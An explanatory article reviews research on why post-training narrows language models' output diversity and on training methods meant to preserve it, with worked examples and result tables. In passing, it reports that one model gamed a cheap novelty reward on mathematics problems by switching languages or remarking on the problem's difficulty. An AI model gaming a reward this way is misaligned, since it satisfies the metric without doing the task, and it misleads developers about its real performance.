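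The comparison also indicates that tuning itself raises the error. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A version of Qwen2.5 with more pretraining on code but no instruction tuning did slightly better than the base model. The team then added 1.25 times the difference between the OLMo 2 SFT and base weights to the base model. This raised the error from the SFT model's 0.32 to 0.41 without any new data.

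Most of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, so they may be a poor guide to fiction. On five open-ended survey tasks, rewording the question between calls raised the entropy of four tuned models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats. That is the same increase as having about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A fixed prompt can therefore make a model's range look narrower than it would across different wordings of the same request.

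### Rare rhymes in a million poems

Researchers can also look for rare output without a special prompt by drawing a very large number of samples. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 tuned models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would shape the results. Each of the 16 tuned models then answered about 70,000 prompts.

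The poems relied heavily on stock words and phrases. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model rhymed thousands of different words. The number of different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, ranged from 9,817 for the smallest Qwen model to 20,077 for the largest Gemma model. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models have a large stock of rhymes and seldom use most of it.

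The most common 1% of rhyming pairs supplied between 30.7% and 49.8% of each model's rhymes. In 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation, the figure was 11.9%. The researchers warn that these poems don't match the models' in form or topic, and that the collection is far smaller. The difference in size alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a poet takes half of all rhymes evenly from 100 stock pairs and invents a new pair for each of the others:

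| Rhymes in the collection | Different pairs | Pairs in the top 1% | Their share of all rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 501 | 50% |

The poet's habits are the same in both rows, but in the larger collection the top 1% is big enough to include every stock pair. Comparing the human poems with equally small random samples from each model would remove this effect.

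The study also didn't test base models, so it can't show whether tuning made rare rhymes rarer or eliminated some of them. Counting a pair as within a model's reach because it appears once in 70,000 poems is a very generous standard, since most users would never see it. Many rare words may have appeared only because a poem had an unusual topic. Others were mistakes, such as "unrelentless", which Qwen models used in 20 poems. Matthews and Hamilton didn't assess the quality of the poems, so the large number of rhymes isn't evidence that many of them were good.

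### When the model stops following the request

Tests that rely on a prompt work only if the model still follows the prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied how training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two answers that express opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

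At intervals, they gave each model new questions in three ways:

- with no instruction about which side to take
- with an instruction to answer according to one side
- with a request to identify which answer expressed that side

Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question when given no instructions. That alone could be a harmless default, but with more training or a weaker KL penalty, they also became less able to take the other side when told to. Both effects extended to topics not covered in training.

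On most questions where the model didn't follow the instruction, it also failed to identify which answer expressed the requested side, so most of the failures were not refusals. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 models whose steerability and recognition had fallen almost to zero and briefly trained them to identify the answers for both sides. Both measures rose above 90%, while the models largely kept the default from their earlier training.

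Very few updates could restore the ability, so it was probably still latent, meaning that light training could bring it out. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the models may have transferred what they learned from one to the other without recovering an earlier ability. Either way, a failed prompt is poor evidence that a model has permanently lost an ability.

Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the loss for writing. When the models answered in their own words, steerability still declined, but later in training, and some models that no longer chose the other side's answer could still argue for it. Similarly, a model trained hard enough towards spare prose might at first write it by default, and later even when a user asks for ornate prose. Dierking and colleagues trained each model on a single, deliberately one-sided set of questions, so it remains unknown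 how much ordinary preference training would have this effect on fiction.

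## Training methods meant to keep diversity

A better prompt can bring back some of the variety that a tuned model rarely shows. Developers can also try to keep that variety during training by changing the reward, the preference pairs or the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

### Making every good response equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula for the optimum of penalised training to calculate the reward each good response would need for all good responses to be equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), replaces the original rewards with these during training.

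The developer sets a threshold τ, and responses that score below it keep their ordinary reward R. Among the sampled responses that reach the threshold, the algorithm picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This response, z, is the anchor. Every response y that reaches the threshold then receives

R(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

instead of its own score. The second term is larger for rarer responses, by exactly enough to cancel the effect of the prior.

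In the earlier example of the four story openings, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.5, the letter and the inventory both qualify, with priors of 9% and 1%. The letter is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.5, while the inventory receives 1.5 + 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.72.

| Opening | Ordinary reward | Reward under MARA | Ordinary optimum | Optimum under MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 2% |
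| Dialogue | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9% | 8% |
| A letter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.6% | 45% |
| An inventory | 2.0 | 1.72 | 93% | 45% |

MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so the inventory's average ordinary reward drops from 1.96 to 1.69. The added variety lowers the average reward whenever some good responses are better than others.

When applied to whole texts, the formula has two side effects. It makes individual texts equally likely, so a kind of story with many good versions still gets most of the probability. It also favours longer texts. Suppose two good stories both average 2 nats per token under the reference model, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 1,000. The longer story's log-probability is 1,000 nats lower, so at β = 0.001 it gets an extra point of reward.

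In the test where a model had to answer 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two answers about equally often, whereas nearly all the ordinary runs had settled on one. For open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, with the threshold set at an upper percentile of the sampled scores. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. They tested the trained models on NoveltyBench prompts, with ten responses to each, and scored quality with a second reward model.

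| Model | Quality score | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Different responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe the result as better diversity with no loss in quality, though no people judged the responses. Diversity did improve in wording and in the number of different responses, but not in embedding distance, which fell below the untrained model's in every trained version. With the usual penalty, MARA's lead in the number of different responses is also no larger than the standard error of about 0.25. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of different responses, so MARA had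 little collapse to prevent.

The method costs almost nothing to run, because training with a KL penalty already computes the probabilities it needs.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each response's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight responses give answer A, two give answer B and both answers earn 1, A's reward becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 4. In theory, the trained model then produces each outcome in proportion to its original reward. With the four openings, it would begin 35% of the stories with inventories, 26% with letters, 21% with dialogue and still 18% with weather, the worst opening.

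This target is poorly suited to reward models trained on preference pairs, because their scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 points to every score would bring the target probabilities of all four openings to between 24% and 26%. The method also requires outcomes that recur within a group. If all eight stories in a group count as different, it multiplies every reward by eight, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

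The published tests cover grids, puzzles and molecules, and the scaling adds very little computation. In their conference poster on the method, *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, Sinha, Elango and Liu note that it works with algorithms such as GRPO that have no separate critic network, but can't replace PPO.

### Rewarding distinct responses

To reward variety in stories, an algorithm has to decide which stories count as the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to do this. Their method, Darling, handles each prompt in four steps:

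1. The model writes eight responses.
2. The classifier sorts them into groups with the same meaning.
3. Each response receives a distinctness score, which is the share of the other responses that belong to a different group.
4. The algorithm multiplies the reward model's score by the distinctness score and trains on the product.

Consider again the four ghost stories that scored 2, 3, 3 and 6, and suppose the second and fourth have the same plot. The advantages below are differences from the group's mean, since Darling doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

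| Story | Score | Distinctness | Product | Advantage from score alone | Advantage under Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 4 | +2.5 | +1.25 |

The third story is no better than the second, but training now makes it more likely because it has a plot of its own.

Multiplying the two quantities makes the outcome depend on where the reward model's zero happens to lie. If every score were 10 points higher, the products would be 12, 8.7, 13 and 10.7, and the update would discourage the best story. Li and colleagues also tested a version that standardises the quantities and adds them. This version avoids the problem and did nearly as well on both quality and variety.

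The team trained two tuned Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score quality. GPT-4o judged the comparisons behind the win rates in the table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the separate creative-writing benchmark that produced the Elo ratings.

| Model | Creative-writing win rate | Creative-writing Elo | Different responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
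| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| After Darling | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 89.7% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| After Darling | 91.2% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

Ordinary GRPO cut the smaller model's number of distinct responses by more than half, and Darling prevented the loss. But the last column comes from NoveltyBench, whose classifier learned from the same human annotations as Darling's. The two classifiers may therefore make the same mistakes, and training could raise the NoveltyBench score by exploiting them.

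The Elo ratings provide more independent evidence that the writing improved. Compared with similarly rated models, the smaller Darling model did best on criteria for originality and avoiding cliché. But these criteria apply to one text at a time, so a model that wrote the same unusual story every time could do well on them.

The classifier can count answers as different when a user would consider them the same. In one published example, the user asks for a single shop to visit first for a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a long justification for each. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user who wanted the name of a shop would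 see a repeat.

The team also removed GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in score, and much of the gain depends on this change. When they kept the division, the smaller model gave only 3.35 different responses. Removing the division without adding a diversity reward raised GRPO's figure only from 2.08 to 2.28.

A signal that took less computation worked less well. The team replaced the classifier with a count of four-token runs that appeared in no other response to the prompt. Judged quality was similar, but the model gave only 3.59 different responses. On mathematics problems, it learned to get the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Darling's classifier needs up to 28 extra comparisons for each prompt, and it must be trained on labelled pairs. For mathematics, the team had to train a second classifier on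 labels written by a language model.

### Choosing unusual examples for DPO

Developers who use DPO can favour variety when they choose or weight the preference pairs. According to Li and colleagues, Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the most distinctive of the high-quality responses as the preferred example and the least distinctive response as the rejected one. Suppose four stories score 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the developer accepts anything above 4. If the story that scored 5 has a more unusual plot than the one that scored 6, it becomes the preferred example. The model gets no signal that the story that scored 6 was better, so the threshold limits how much quality the developer gives up for variety.

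Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model this way as a comparison for Darling. The trained model gave 4.34 different responses out of ten, about twice as many as after GRPO, but its creative-writing win rate was lower, at 54.4%. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the emphasis on unusual responses may not explain the lower win rate.

In the same year, Chung and colleagues proposed Diversified DPO, a softer version of this idea that gives a pair more weight when the preferred response differs from the other responses to the prompt. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on their own data. The embedding distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.236, the highest of any model they tested, but the share of complete stories fell from 72.6% to 1.7%.

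Human readers rated the quality of these stories at 1.8 out of 5. A failure this large may come from the data or settings in this run, so it isn't a fair measure of what diversified DPO can do. The result does show that embedding distance can nearly double while the stories become unusable.

Both methods need several responses to each prompt and a measure of how unusual each one is. Apart from that, they take about as much compute as ordinary DPO.

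### Training on fiction first

A diversity reward can only reinforce variety that the model samples, so Solati Dehkordi and Lampos widen the model's range before reinforcement learning. To build their system, DivLM, they continue pretraining a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. The resulting model doesn't follow instructions, so they subtract the original base model's weights from those of its tuned version and add 60% of the difference to the new model. Adding a larger share made the model more reliable but less varied.

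They then train the model with GRPO, using ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts. A language model judge and some simple checks test whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary on itself. A story that passes at least two of these three tests also earns a diversity reward, which is the average of its scores for genre, style, tone and names.

For tone, a judge labels each story humorous, sombre or neutral, and the ideal split of ten stories is 4, 3 and 3. If eight are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story scores 0.33 and the other two score 0.67. The score for names falls more sharply with repetition. If five of the ten stories have a hero called Elias and no other names, each of those five shares its only name with four of the other nine stories and scores (1 − 4/9)⁵, or 0.05. The other five can still earn this part of the reward in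 full.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new prompts, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is the original tuned model.

| Measure | Original tuned model | Fiction pretraining only | Reinforcement learning only | Both (DivLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stories | 0.726 | 0.111 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Average quality | 0.922 | 0.742 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Diversity reward | 0.378 | 0.570 | 0.447 | 0.705 |
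| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.226 |

The same diversity reward had much less effect on the original tuned model than on the model trained on more fiction. This supports the idea that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can find. DivLM's ten stories covered an average of 3.4 of the nine genres, compared with 1.9 for the original model. The human stories for the same prompts were even further apart, with an embedding distance of 0.297.

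Most of these measures overlap with the training reward, but the study also had three people rate sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. DivLM averaged 3.9 out of 5 for diversity and 4.0 for quality. A rival method that uses an embedding-based measure of diversity had the same quality rating but averaged 2.8 for diversity. The evaluators didn't see stories by the original model. But the rival's variety was close to the original's on the automatic measures, so the ratings suggest that the evaluators would also have noticed DivLM's improvement over the original model.

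DivLM takes a moderate amount of computation. The fiction pretraining trains only a small set of added weights, but the judge has to label 30,000 stories in each pass through the training prompts. The three quality checks are also lenient enough that a dull story can pass them all, though the readers' ratings suggest that most of the stories were better than that.

### Choosing a subject before writing

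Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent the loss of variety during SFT. They separate what a response is about, z, from how the model writes it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The sum runs over possible subjects. Ordinary SFT changes both factors, so a model that learns good prose from examples about villages also learns to write about villages. The team wants SFT to change only the second factor.

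During pretraining, short tags precede each passage and give details such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. In SFT, the responses also have tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good response for a given set of tags without direct training on which tags to choose. When a user sends a request, the model first writes a set of tags and then a response that fits them.

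The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on the Tülu 3 SFT data. To measure variety, they had a language model label eight features of each generated story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. The figures are the average entropy of those labels, and higher entropy means more variety.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
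| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| SFT with tags, but none written before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, Springer and colleagues report six times less collapse than with ordinary SFT, with tags recovering about 85% of the lost variety. Tags recovered 73% in the smallest model and 56% in the middle one.

In a second experiment to test what causes the loss, the team fine-tuned the largest model on about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model's stories covered a wider range of topics when the training data did. With tags, the range depended much less on the data. This is strong evidence that narrow SFT examples can reduce variety without any preference training.

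The evidence on quality is weaker. Qwen3-30B wrote the training tags, labelled the stories' features and judged their quality, so the three steps may share the same errors. At equal judged quality, the models with tags were more varied, and they scored within about a point and a half of ordinary SFT on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But one published story moves from a soaring crime rate to "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". In another, the tags name Mir Hussein, and the story introduces a woman called Amira, then names the couple as Mir Hussein and Abbey. Small models often write incoherent prose, so only a test on a larger model could show whether readers would enjoy the extra variety.

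This method is also the hardest to adopt. A large model has to annotate the pretraining text. Developers can't apply the method to a model they have already pretrained, because adding tags only at the SFT stage left variety close to ordinary SFT. The team also didn't test the effect of later reinforcement learning. A reward for the whole response would also reinforce the tags that led to high scores, unless developers excluded the tags from the update.

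### What the metrics leave out

A diversity reward imperfectly measures the variety readers notice, just as a quality reward imperfectly measures what they enjoy. Training can raise the diversity reward by varying only the features it measures. Ten stories could have different settings and no names in common, yet all follow a lonely craftsman who receives a letter, grieves and makes peace with the past.

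*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that variety in stories' emotional arcs (the order in which fortunes rise and fall) and types of opening still collapsed under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. The abstract doesn't name the methods or give figures, so it is more a warning about common metrics than evidence against any particular method.

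Other parts of a story depend on its emotional arc. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that model-written stories varied little in their arcs. Asking the models for a particular arc also increased variety in theme, setting, conflict and character, although they struggled with arcs in which things go badly for the hero. A developer could add arcs to DivLM's reward or to the annotation tags, but other features would remain unmeasured.

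A better test would measure features that played no part in training. DivLM comes closest to passing such a test, since readers rated their general impression of its variety instead of counting genres or names. Darling and MARA have no comparable ratings from readers. For MARA, even the automatic measures give conflicting results on whether variety increased.

### When variety is unwanted

Many requests leave little room for useful differences between responses. For school-level mathematics problems in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, reinforcement learning on the Instruct line removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's, as the model settled on the most common correct method. This loss doesn't matter to a user who only needs the answer.

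A diversity reward can favour a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose a model names the capital of France eight times, answering Paris seven times and Lyon once. Under Darling's rule, each correct answer has a distinctness of 1/7 and the wrong one has 1. If the reward model scores each Paris answer 6 and the Lyon answer 1, multiplying score by distinctness gives 0.86 for Paris and 1.0 for Lyon, so training favours Lyon. The published results contain weak evidence of this problem. On a set of difficult general prompts, the smaller Llama model's win rate was 31.1% after Darling and 33.9% after GRPO, though the margins of error overlap.

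The danger is smaller when a program checks the answers, because a wrong answer gets zero reward however unusual it is. Li and colleagues found that Darling raised single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics by 3.5 points over GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Trying different methods during training apparently helped the models find better ones.

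Creative requests can also fix some features and leave others open. Someone who asks for a ghost story doesn't want another genre, and a novelist who asks for the next chapter needs the characters to keep their names. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags should describe only choices the prompt hasn't made. A diversity reward would need the same restriction, so the judge would have to infer from each request what the user has left open.
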